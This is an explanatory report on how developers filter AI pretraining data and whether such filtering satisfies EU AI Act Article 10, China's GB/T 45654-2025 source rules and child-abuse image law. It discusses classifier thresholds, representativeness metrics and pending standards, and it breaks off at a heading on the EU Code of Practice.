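# Legal Data Quality Requirements and Safety Filtering of AI Pretraining Data

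## What pretraining filters do and why the law has an interest in them

Developers discard most of the text they collect before they train a large language model. Some of the discarded text is junk, some is abusive, and some could help a person build a weapon. Legislators have begun to set standards for the data behind AI systems, and the best known of these laws, the European Union's AI Act, calls in certain cases for data that is representative and complete. Whether a heavily filtered corpus meets that standard depends on what developers removed and how.

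### Pretraining and its raw material

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The developer splits a very large corpus into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to raise the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ) over the corpus, where p is the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it. This objective takes only the text into account, so a token from a slur in a forum post has the same weight as a token from a theorem, and text outside the corpus does not contribute to the sum.

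Most of this text comes from the web, and much of it from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly copies part of the public web and gives the copies away. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages, about 371 tebibytes. Common Crawl supplied most of the corpus for *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI. The 20.7-trillion-token corpus for *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) also includes Common Crawl data, up to October 2025, along with code, PDF documents and machine-written text.

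Raw web pages make poor training material because they are full of advertisements, navigation bars and repeated boilerplate. Simple rules about length and repetition remove many of these pages. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, such rules and a check on web addresses together removed 76% of the pool. One rule discards any document with fewer than five sentences. Although that rule was not written with safety in mind, it also determines whether short posts and comments stay in the corpus.

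The other reason for removing text is harm. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, point out that harmful content grows in proportion as a dataset grows, and that a freshly pretrained model can repeat stereotypes, leak private information and give advice on illegal acts. Developers try to correct this by finetuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples. But a little more finetuning can undo the correction, and *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's project on filtering for models with public weights, starts from the observation that refusal training only suppresses knowledge the model still has. Removing the text before pretraining therefore looks like the more direct remedy.

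### The main kinds of filter

A pretraining filter is any rule or model used to decide which text to remove from the corpus before pretraining. Five types of filter matter most for the legal question.

The word blocklist is the oldest and crudest filter. It discards any page whose text contains a word on a list. The standard example is C4, a cleaned 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Its original version dropped every document that contained any entry from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", according to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023). The filter assigns no score and ignores context, so the same word can remove both a page of sexual health advice and a page of pornography.

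A web-address blocklist filters pages by their address alone, whatever they say. Olmo 3's developers removed pages whose addresses contained banned words or word fragments, using lists that earlier projects had compiled. This takes very little compute, but *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) warns that lists of domains and lists of words may both accidentally exclude a large amount of data. Olmo 3's address filter removed a smaller share than that warning suggests, 0.9% of the pool, though this was still 2.3 billion documents.

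Toxicity classifiers replace the word list with a model that scores how hateful, abusive or obscene a text is. The Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, appears repeatedly in the literature. Its makers trained it on online forum comments that human annotators had marked for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. It returns a number between 0 (unlikely to be toxic) and 1 (very likely), and model developers remove text that scores above a threshold they choose. Longpre and colleagues judge it far more accurate than word rules, but note that it labels some neutral text as toxic and that its training data reflects the annotators' norms.

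A quality classifier, by contrast, selects pages that resemble writing taken to be good. The developer assembles a reference set of such writing, trains a model to distinguish it from ordinary web pages, and keeps the pages most like it. For GPT-3 the reference set was Wikipedia, books and a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to; for LLaMA it was pages that Wikipedia cites. A text can therefore be excluded for being unlike the reference set, even if it contains nothing objectionable. "Quality" is thus a term of art. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines it as a document's usefulness for pretraining as predicted by a classifier, which is not a property of the document itself. The prediction can also depend on style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia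 articles, and a widely used classifier reversed its decision on about 7% of them, admitting text it would otherwise have excluded.

Hazard filters, the newest family, remove knowledge useful for causing serious harm, such as dual-use biology. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, built one at Anthropic for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and compared several ways of scoring a document. One measured the density of terms such as the names of dangerous substances. Another used a "canary" model trained on harmful text, and flagged any document that this model predicted much better than an ordinary model did. They chose a small language model finetuned on labelled examples, because a large one would have taken too much compute to run over a whole corpus. Here too, the developer removes every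 document that scores above a threshold.

### Thresholds and the two errors

Any score-based filter can mistakenly remove harmless text or keep harmful text. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Perspective's documentation recommends a threshold anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the user's goals, which leaves the choice almost entirely to the developer.

To take an invented example, suppose a corpus has one million documents, 10,000 of them toxic. With the threshold at 0.9, the classifier catches 6,000 of the toxic documents and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 990,000 harmless ones, or 4,950. The developer finds this too lax and lowers the threshold to 0.5. The classifier now catches 9,000 toxic documents but wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones, or 29,700. More than three quarters of what the filter removes is now harmless, and 1,000 toxic documents are still in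 the corpus. Even a good classifier can do this, because harmless text outnumbers toxic text by 99 to 1 and a small error rate on the harmless documents therefore produces many errors.

The distribution of those errors across groups matters for the law. Suppose speakers of one dialect wrote 1% of the harmless documents, or 9,900, and a tenth of the wrongly flagged documents are theirs. They lose 2,970 documents. The removal rate for their harmless writing (the share the filter takes out) is 30%, while the whole corpus shrinks by less than 4%. A developer who looks only at the total will not notice that the data's representativeness, meaning how well it reflects the people and settings a system should serve, has changed considerably for that group. Real filters also remove text unevenly, and Anwar and colleagues cite evidence that simple ones disproportionately remove text from and about marginalised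 groups.

The example also assumes that somebody knows which documents are really toxic, but nobody has labelled a corpus of this size. Longpre and colleagues specify that by "toxic" or "quality" they mean only that a document triggered a classifier. Harm also often depends on context. A slur may occur in an attack, a court report or a historian's quotation, and a filter that detects the word or the tone may treat all three alike.

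### Three aims that do not coincide

Developers filter pretraining data for at least three purposes: to make the model's output less toxic, to limit its dangerous knowledge, and to improve its general performance. These purposes require removing different texts, though discussions of "cleaning" the data tend to treat them as one. A well-edited article on the synthesis of a nerve agent is polite and informative, so a toxicity classifier will pass it and a quality classifier may well score it highly, although a hazard filter should remove it. A thread of insults about a football match would probably fail the toxicity and quality classifiers but pass the hazard filter.

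There is fairly strong evidence that filtering to reduce toxicity and filtering to improve performance can conflict. Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered data. Removing toxic text made the models generate less toxic text but generalise worse. Removing low-quality text improved performance across the tasks tested, even though it left less data to learn from, but it substantially increased toxic generation. These models are small by present standards, and the effects may differ in size in larger ones.

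However, a second result supports the same conclusion. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran a quality classifier over web sentences that mention known people. It removed 45% of all the sentences but kept 69% of those that word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged. Random deletion at the same overall rate would have kept 55%. By this measure, the quality classifier was somewhat more likely to keep toxic sentences than the rest.

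Quality filtering does, however, have a good record of improving performance. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) cites DCLM, a public project for comparing ways of curating web data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM's filtered corpus scored 64% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. It scored 6.6 percentage points higher than an earlier open model, with 40% less computation.

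A legal defence of filtering has to distinguish between these aims. A rule that encourages developers to remove dangerous knowledge does not support a quality filter whose real purpose is to raise test scores, and quality filters tend to remove the most text.

### What developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed how developers describe their filtering in 55 technical reports on English-language models. They found the reports through six public leaderboards and the reports' own references, searched them for words such as "filter", "toxic", "bias" and "hate", and sorted the methods into eight strategies. Four are families already described: word rules, web-address blocklists, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers. Two others select text instead of filtering it. Early models such as BERT used only sources with an established reputation, which for BERT were Wikipedia and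 a collection of books, while others started from a seed such as the pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. In the seventh strategy, people help choose the sources. BLOOM's developers, for example, held events with language communities to list sites worth including. The eighth, "safety policy", is hardly a method. It includes Google's report on Gemini, in which Google wrote that the team filtered harmful content "based on our policies". It also includes Meta's report on Llama 3, whose team detected toxic text without removing it and used the labels at a later step.

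None of the eight is a hazard filter. This may reflect the survey's design more than developers' practice, because Stranisci and Hardmeier defined harm as harm to groups vulnerable to discrimination and chose search terms to fit that definition.

Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of any filtering strategy for ten models, among them GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. That count is slightly too high, because two of the ten, Alpaca and Zephyr, are finetuned versions of models that other organisations had pretrained. The trend they describe is still clear enough. The first generation of developers did not consider harmful content in pretraining data. The second published its filters and sometimes its data, as with C4, which was released in both filtered and unfiltered versions. Most recent reports describe filtering in general terms and release neither the code nor the results. Stranisci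 and Hardmeier credit the period of openness to a 2021 critique of large language models by Bender and colleagues, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because C4 is older than the critique.

Later evidence supports the finding of decline. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Part of that drop comes from a harder test, because only nine indicators carried over unchanged and the team made several others stricter. But some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to publish, and training data was among the most opaque subjects in all three editions of the index. On basic properties of the data, such as its size and mix of languages, companies earned an average of 15% of the available points, and eight earned none. Wan and colleagues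 suggest copyright lawsuits as one reason.

A more recent case is Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which mentions cleaning and filtering the training data with methods "including deduplication and classification" but does not specify what the classifiers detect. Olmo 3's developers disclosed more, publishing every step of their web pipeline and the share of documents each step removed.

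### The legal question

An outsider cannot calculate a removal rate for any group without knowing the filter, the threshold or the discarded text. A downstream provider, a company that builds its own system on somebody else's model, often cannot either. This matters because Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data behind certain high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for the system's intended purpose, while other rules give developers reason to remove toxic or dangerous text. Can a developer remove such text and still have data that is legally representative and complete? And if filtering removes something valuable, is any particular company legally responsible?

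## What the law requires of training data

Article 10, the AI Act's main rule on data, does not require a data set to include everything. It treats cleaning as an ordinary step in preparing data, and it attaches a qualifier to nearly every quality it requires. How much a developer may filter therefore depends more on those qualifiers than on the words "representative" and "complete".

### Which systems Article 10 covers, and when

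Article 10 applies only to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because their use is on a list annexed to the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people for credit. Others are high-risk under product safety law because the AI is a safety component of a regulated product, as in robot-assisted surgery. In both cases the duty falls on the provider, which is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

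Providers do not have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists both dates. Members had approved the delay in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to a press release, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the aim is to prevent legal uncertainty.

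For AI in products, the duty may also narrow before it takes effect. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the whole Act, shows a new paragraph, Article 2(13), that allows limits on several requirements, including Article 10, where certain product laws already give equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems and the limits.

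The Omnibus changed little in Article 10 itself. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the amended text, and the earlier wording appears in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, slides by Davenport (2025), the convenor of the working group drafting the European data standard. Paragraphs 2, 3 and 4, which contain the substance, are the same in both. Legislators deleted paragraph 5, on using sensitive personal data to detect bias, and moved the subject to a new Article 4a. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) is right, as far as training data is concerned, to call the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and to argue that Brussels mainly bought itself time.

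Paragraph 1 covers training, validation and testing data. The developer uses training data to fit the system's learnable parameters. Validation data is used to evaluate the trained system and tune the settings of the training process. Testing data is used to check independently, before the system goes on the market, that it performs as expected. Under paragraph 6, a system that involves no training, such as one built from hand-written rules, has to meet the criteria only for its testing data.

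Pretraining fits a model's parameters, so a pretraining corpus meets the definition of training data. It is harder to determine whether Article 10 applies to a corpus that a different company assembled and filtered.

### Governance practices

Paragraph 2 requires data governance and management practices that suit the system's intended purpose, and lists eight matters they must cover. The list is about procedure, and most of it maps easily onto the decisions behind a pretraining filter:

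- The relevant design choices would include which classifier to use and where to set its threshold.
- The origin of the data and the way the developer collected it come next, with the original purpose of collection if the data is personal.
- Preparation covers annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation.
- The developer must formulate its assumptions about what the data measures and represents. A quality classifier depends on a large one, that text resembling its reference set is better text.
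- The developer must assess whether enough suitable data is available.
- The last three matters are possible biases, measures against them, and gaps in the data.

The Act lists cleaning among the operations that a provider has to govern, so filtering does not make a data set unlawfully incomplete merely because it deletes documents. The Act does not define cleaning, but engineers normally use the word to include removing unwanted documents. Some filters may still be unlawful, because a provider who cleans carelessly breaches the same clause that permits cleaning.

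The clauses on bias go further and give a reason to remove some text. A provider must examine the data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Suppose the model behind a CV-sorting tool was trained on thousands of forum posts that call one nationality lazy. If the tool might mark down applicants of that nationality as a result, deleting the posts is an obvious measure to consider.

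But the same two clauses can count against a filter. If a toxicity classifier removes 30% of the harmless writing by speakers of one dialect, the filtering may have introduced a bias, which the provider must also examine. The clause on gaps also requires the provider to identify shortcomings in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them, which is difficult without knowing what the filter removed.

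These clauses provide less support for hazard filters. The required examination covers *biases* that affect health and safety, and a recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous without being biased. A provider that wants to justify removing dual-use biology under Article 10 would have a better argument under paragraph 3, that its system does not need the material.

### The quality criteria and their qualifiers

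Paragraph 3 opens with four criteria. Data sets must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", and they must also be complete and without errors, though only "to the best extent possible". The sentence closes with the phrase "in view of the intended purpose". The Commission's short, non-binding summary of the article omits these qualifiers and describes data that is relevant, representative and free of errors, which makes the duty seem much stricter than it is.

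Relevance is the only criterion without a qualifier of its own. It is more plausible to apply it to the data set as a whole than to each document, and to ask whether the data contributes to a skill the system needs, such as a command of ordinary language. Most web pages have nothing to do with a task like sorting CVs, so if every document had to bear on the task, nobody could build a high-risk system on a general web corpus. On the broader reading, even a thread of insults about football, which a document-by-document test would exclude, may be relevant as a sample of how people write when they are angry.

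**"Sufficiently"** qualifies "representative", so a data set need not mirror the population exactly, and some under-representation is lawful. The Act gives no figure for how much. For most providers, the word loosens the duty, because it replaces a comparison anyone could check with a judgment about what is enough. It could occasionally make the duty stricter. If a group makes up one person in a thousand, a perfectly proportional data set may contain too little of its writing for a model to learn from, and a sufficient amount would then be more than the group's share.

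The phrase **"to the best extent possible"** qualifies the requirements that data be free of errors and complete. It obliges developers to make an effort rather than achieve a result, which is realistic because nobody can guarantee that a corpus of billions of pages is flawless. The phrase is less useful to developers who filter their data, however. A developer could not have included text that never existed in digital form or that it had no right to use, but it did have the text its filter removed. A strict regulator could say that keeping that text was possible.

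Filtering can be defended on the ground that the law requires data sets to be free of errors and complete to the best possible extent, and these two qualities can conflict. Removing garbled or mislabelled documents reduces errors, but every classifier also removes some sound documents. The best possible extent must then be some balance of the two. This defence suits a filter for junk better than one for toxicity. A slur in a forum post is offensive, but it is not an error in any usual sense, and the post may accurately record what somebody wrote.

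The phrase "in view of the intended purpose" probably limits the duty most. Grammatically it could modify "complete" alone, but it makes more sense applied to the whole list, since data can only be relevant to something or representative of someone. The Act defines intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions of use. Completeness therefore depends on that use, and a corpus for a credit-scoring system can be complete without pornography or instructions for making explosives. But pupils writing history exams about the persecution of a minority will quote the propaganda against it, so a blocklist that removed every page containing those words would remove material that a system for scoring the exams needs.

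Since the provider sets the purpose, it has a good deal of control over the test. A company whose documentation limits a recruitment tool to engineering posts and applications in standard German needs data about fewer people than one that offers the tool for any job. But the definition of purpose covers "promotional or sales materials and statements" as well as the instructions for use and technical documentation, so a provider cannot advertise a tool for everyone and then defend its data by citing a narrow clause in the manual.

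The next sentence of paragraph 3 requires the data to have "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the persons or groups "in relation to whom" the provider intends the system to be used. For a CV-sorting tool, those people are the applicants, even though the recruiter uses it. This part of Article 10 comes closest to protecting a particular dialect, but "appropriate" and "where applicable" leave room for argument too.

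The last sentence lets a provider meet the criteria with a combination of data sets. Suppose one in ten applicants for a job writes in a second language. A provider has 90,000 application letters, of which 2% come from such applicants, and acquires another 10,000, of which 82% do. Neither set resembles the pool of applicants, but together they contain 10,000 second-language letters out of 100,000, or one in ten. This matters for filtering because a developer may remove too much from one source and make up for it from another.

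It is unclear how far the concession extends when the data sets differ enormously in size. Adding ten million tokens of a missing dialect to a filtered corpus of ten trillion changes its composition by one part in a million, which is negligible by token count. But if the developer uses those tokens for finetuning at the end of training, they may affect the model far more than their number suggests. Article 10 contains no rule for weighing one stage of training against another.

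However, the sentence should not be read as allowing a good test set to make up for poor training data. Testing data provides an independent evaluation, and the model does not learn from it. A representative test set can reveal that a system fails speakers of a dialect, but it cannot supply the training examples the system needed to understand them.

### The setting in which people use the system

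Paragraph 4 also requires data sets to take into account the particular characteristics of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. A tool for scoring school exams in Ireland needs different data from one used in Greece, even if the software is the same.

The behavioural setting may be the hardest to account for in pretraining filters. For example, applicants using a chat-based job screening system write in fragments and skip punctuation. Olmo 3's five-sentence minimum would remove much of the writing that most resembles those conversations, and could leave the data poorly matched to the setting.

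This requirement is also loosely worded. The provider has to take the setting into account only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", and it can do that without reproducing the setting in its data. The Commission's summary describes a stronger duty, to "reflect" the characteristics of the environment. A provider that considered informal writing, tested the system on it and found no loss of accuracy could reasonably claim to have met the binding text without adding any documents.

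### The missing standard

EU product law normally settles such questions through harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that recognised standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Following them is voluntary, but once the Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the Official Journal, a system that complies with it has a presumption of conformity with the matching legal requirements. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, this shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority has to show that the system does not conform.

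The Commission asked two such bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025, a deadline they missed. A second request in 2025 extended the deadline to August 2026, according to slides from the Council of the EU, although the European Parliament's timeline gives August 2025. The bodies have missed both dates for most of the standards. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that Commission officials attributed the delay largely to a shortage of technical expertise.

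The relevant standard for Article 10 is the draft prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of data sets. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, its scope includes metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. These closely match the criteria in paragraph 3, with correctness in place of freedom from errors. An outline from June 2025 on Davenport's slides has chapters on governance, raw data, annotations, the release and maintenance of data sets, and their use in AI, including the independence of testing data. Pretraining filters would presumably fall under the chapter on raw data, which has subsections on poisoned data and removing bias.

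What formulas the draft contains is not public, because ongoing projects are confidential. An illustration can still show how much depends on them. In the invented corpus from the previous section, the filter kept 960,300 of the 990,000 harmless documents, and 6,930 of the 9,900 in the dialect. One possible measure of completeness is the share of harmless text that survives:

completeness = harmless documents kept ÷ harmless documents collected

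For the whole corpus this gives 97%, which looks excellent. For the dialect it gives 70%. A possible measure of representativeness compares a group's share of the data with its share of the people the system is for:

representativeness = share of the data ÷ share of the population

The dialect's share of the harmless text falls from 1% to about 0.72%. If its speakers are 1% of the people concerned, the filter lowers the score from 1 to 0.72. If they are 5% of job applicants in the region where the tool is sold, the filter lowers an already low score of 0.2 to about 0.14. The same filter has produced scores of 97%, 70%, 0.72 and 0.14, and Article 10 does not specify which is right or what score would be "sufficient".

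A finished standard would settle or at least narrow the choice of metric, but it might not set a minimum value. The published scope mentions metrics, methodology, guidance and requirements but no minimum values, and it is hard to see how one number could suit both exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery. "Sufficiently representative" may also be as hard to standardise as "strictly necessary". According to Davenport's slides, the working group was not standardising the old paragraph 5, partly because nobody knew how to standardise a phrase like the latter.

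ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a companion draft, prEN 18283, as covering bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, whether it comes from the data or the algorithm's design. A toxicity classifier that mistakenly discards text in a dialect would fit that description. A deliberate decision to exclude a category of text, such as weapons biology, probably would not, and a provider would have to defend it under the data standard instead.

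prEN 18284 remains unfinished, according to the latest information. The working group reviewed it over three days in Delft in January 2026 and aimed to send it to the Commission by 15 June for a check before public enquiry, when national members vote and comment. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards body, still listed both drafts as under development. By late October, the only standard with legal effect under the Act was EN 18286, which sets out how a provider should organise its quality management system but has no criteria for data sets.

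Until the data standard appears, a provider can draw on documents that carry no presumption of conformity, such as the international ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning. A 2024 European technical report, described in iTeh Standards' *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context*, adapts measures from that series. Using these documents is reasonable evidence of effort, which helps where the duty is to do one's best. But the provider still has to persuade an authority that it chose the right measure and scored high enough, and two careful providers could reach different answers on the same corpus.

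People outside the standards bodies can do little to influence that choice while the drafts are confidential. The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, addressed the issue on 27 November 2026 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The history of EN 18286 gives an idea of how long prEN 18284 may still take. The public enquiry on EN 18286 closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments and without the required level of approval. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standard took legal effect on 14 October, about eight and a half months later. At that pace, the enquiry on prEN 18284 would have to close by mid-March 2027 for the standard to be in force when the first high-risk rules apply that December. A temporary rule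 could shorten the process. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that passes its enquiry skips the final vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. An objection to how the standard measures representativeness might therefore have no effect until after providers had begun to rely on the standard.

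## Rules that require or encourage filtering

The rules on filtering differ greatly in force. The strongest are criminal laws against possessing certain images, which developers must therefore remove. A detailed Chinese standard comes next. It is formally a recommendation, but companies have practical reasons to follow it. The weakest is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and are built into many systems. The code gives filtering only as an example of what a company might do. Most filtering of web text falls outside all three.

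### Material that is illegal to possess

Child sexual abuse images are the clearest case. *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (Axios, 2023) reports that they are illegal in the United States and most other jurisdictions. Section 2252A of the US criminal code (govinfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*) punishes knowing possession with up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the image shows a child under 12. A person who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them has a defence, but a company that finds hundreds does not qualify for it. The section has no exception for research or AI training.

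Developers can easily acquire such images without knowing it. LAION-5B was a public data set of 5.8 billion captioned web links to images, which the non-profit organisation LAION compiled from Common Crawl. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of it. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B for abuse images, mainly by using hashes, which are short fingerprints of files that can be compared with those of known abuse images. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash also matches a resized or slightly altered copy. Thiel then looked for images similar to the matches and ran classifiers to find new candidates.

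The search found 3,226 suspected items, and outside parties validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers reported the matches to child protection organisations without looking at the images. LAION had distributed only links, but anyone who had used them to download the full set of pictures probably had illegal images on their computer.

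LAION withdrew the data set in December 2023 and released a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION (2024) compared its own hashes with more than 16 million from two child protection organisations, added Thiel's list, and removed 2,236 links. These made up about one in 2.6 million of the links in the data set, and many were probably dead already.

No sensible reading of Article 10 could require a provider to keep these images. The article requires completeness only "to the best extent possible", and a provider cannot keep the images without committing a crime. Removing one item in 2.6 million also does not make a data set noticeably less representative.

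But LAION removed much more than the known links, because its original filters had let the material through and a hash list contains only images that somebody has already found. It also deleted every item that its keyword filter flagged and that a classifier scored above 0.95 for unsafe content. It chose that threshold because none of the confirmed matches had scored lower. This removed 65 million items, or about 29,000 for every known link. A stricter version with a threshold of 0.45 removed 176 million, or 3% of the data set. Criminal law fully explains the first 2,236 deletions and gives a reason for some safety margin, but LAION chose the size of that margin, and a critic could reasonably challenge that choice for making the data set less complete.

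Amazon also filters its AI training data broadly. In 2025 it removed and reported hundreds of thousands of items of suspected child sex abuse material, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). A spokesperson said that the company deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold, which produced a high percentage of false positives. The US duty that The Star describes is to report suspected material, not to search for it. The U.S. Senate's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from July 2025, deals specifically with scraped training data, but would only create a voluntary framework for finding and removing such images, with protection from lawsuits for companies that follow it.

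The US offence concerns images, so it matters for models trained on both images and text, but it gives developers of text-only corpora little reason to filter them.

### China's 5% rule

China has the most detailed rules on filtering text. The binding ones are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Article 4 bars content such as incitement to subvert the state and requires effective measures against discrimination at several stages, including the selection of training data. Article 7 explicitly mentions pretraining, unlike Article 10 of the EU's AI Act. It requires providers to take effective measures to improve the quality of their training data and increase its "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity".

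An earlier draft, AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, would have required providers to be able to *ensure* those four qualities. The final wording is easier to satisfy because providers must improve their data but don't have to reach any particular level. Neither article mentions filtering.

The instructions to filter are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025, and the organisations that drafted it include Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. A provider that follows it works through these steps:

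1. Before collecting anything from a source, the provider checks a random sample of its content. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the provider must not collect from that source.
2. After collecting from a source that passed, the provider samples the data again. If the share now exceeds 5%, none of the data from that source may go into training.
3. The provider filters all the remaining training data to remove individual items, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks.

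A source can be a web domain, a company that supplies data, or a ready-made data set. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* traces the 5% limit to a draft from October 2023, which predates the standard.

Suppose a provider wants to use an online forum with two million posts. It samples 1,000 of them and finds that 62 contain offending material, such as insults about people's home regions or other people's private details. That is 6.2%, so the provider cannot collect any of the forum, including roughly 1,876,000 harmless posts. If the sample had contained 48 such posts, just 14 fewer, the provider could have collected the forum, checked it again and filtered out only about 96,000 posts, or about 5% of the total.

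Chance strongly affects results this close to the limit, and the standard does not specify a sample size for either check. If 4.5% of a forum's posts really are offending, a random sample of 1,000 will exceed 5% about one time in five. The forum has to pass both checks, so it has more than a one in three chance of failing at least one.

Classifier errors can also exclude a source. The hypothetical classifier in the first section wrongly flagged 30% of the harmless documents in one dialect and about 2.7% of other harmless documents. If speakers of that dialect wrote a fifth of a forum's posts, the classifier would flag about 8% of the forum even if every post were harmless. An ordinary filter would remove 30% of the dialect's posts, but the source rule would remove all of them. The standard allows a manual check, which would probably prevent the exclusion, but it also allows a provider to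 rely on keywords or a classifier instead.

The filtered data may still contain some offending items. In an appendix of suggested audit methods, inspectors check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand and expect at least 96% to be clean. They also check at least 10% of the data with software and expect 98% to be clean. If every source in a corpus were exactly at the 5% limit, a provider could pass the manual check by removing about a fifth of the offending items and the software check by removing about three fifths, assuming both methods flagged the same items. A provider therefore has some room to filter gently and keep doubtful text, at least once a source has been accepted.

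The same standard requires providers to increase the variety of their sources and to have several for each language and each type of data, such as text or images. A provider that needs foreign data, which here includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must combine it reasonably with domestic data. A provider that excludes sources under the 5% rule may therefore have to replace them.

However, this is a much weaker duty than representativeness. The suggested audit counts sources and checks the balance of foreign and domestic data, but does not check whose writing the sources contain. A corpus made from several news sites that publish the same official reports could pass the audit and still contain hardly any informal writing.

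The standard's categories also cover much more than what most people would call safety. It lists 31 types of risk, of which 29 count towards the 5% limit. Nine concern discrimination, and others cover privacy, defamation and intellectual property. The first group, content that violates "socialist core values", includes terrorism and pornography, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. No category explicitly covers weapons knowledge, though a provider could probably classify some of it under national security or danger to people's health.

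CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated a draft of a companion standard on pretraining data. Its note on the draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, describes the draft's idea of safety as including censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule. Such rules deliberately exclude this criticism, so a corpus that follows them will under-represent people who hold those opinions.

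Under the standard, a model should still answer some questions on political and social subjects. The appendix suggests a test of at least 500 questions that the model should *not* refuse, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups, gender and health. A keyword filter that removed most discussion of these subjects could leave the model with little to base its answers on. The appendix also recommends a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, and a provider that used it as a simple blocklist could easily cause this problem.

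GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, as the T in its number indicates, and PAI Platform's *China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)* classes it as guidance. Its clauses nevertheless use "shall", and companies have a reason to take them seriously because Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The introduction to GB/T 45654-2025 describes the standard as support for this filing process. An earlier version, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, told providers to assess themselves against its requirements and submit the report when they filed.

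Regulators can also suspend a service for serious breaches of the Interim Measures, so ignoring the standard would be a considerable risk for a company that wants to launch a public chatbot in China. But CSET, which also translated the final standard, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the more demanding measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

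### The EU Code of Practice

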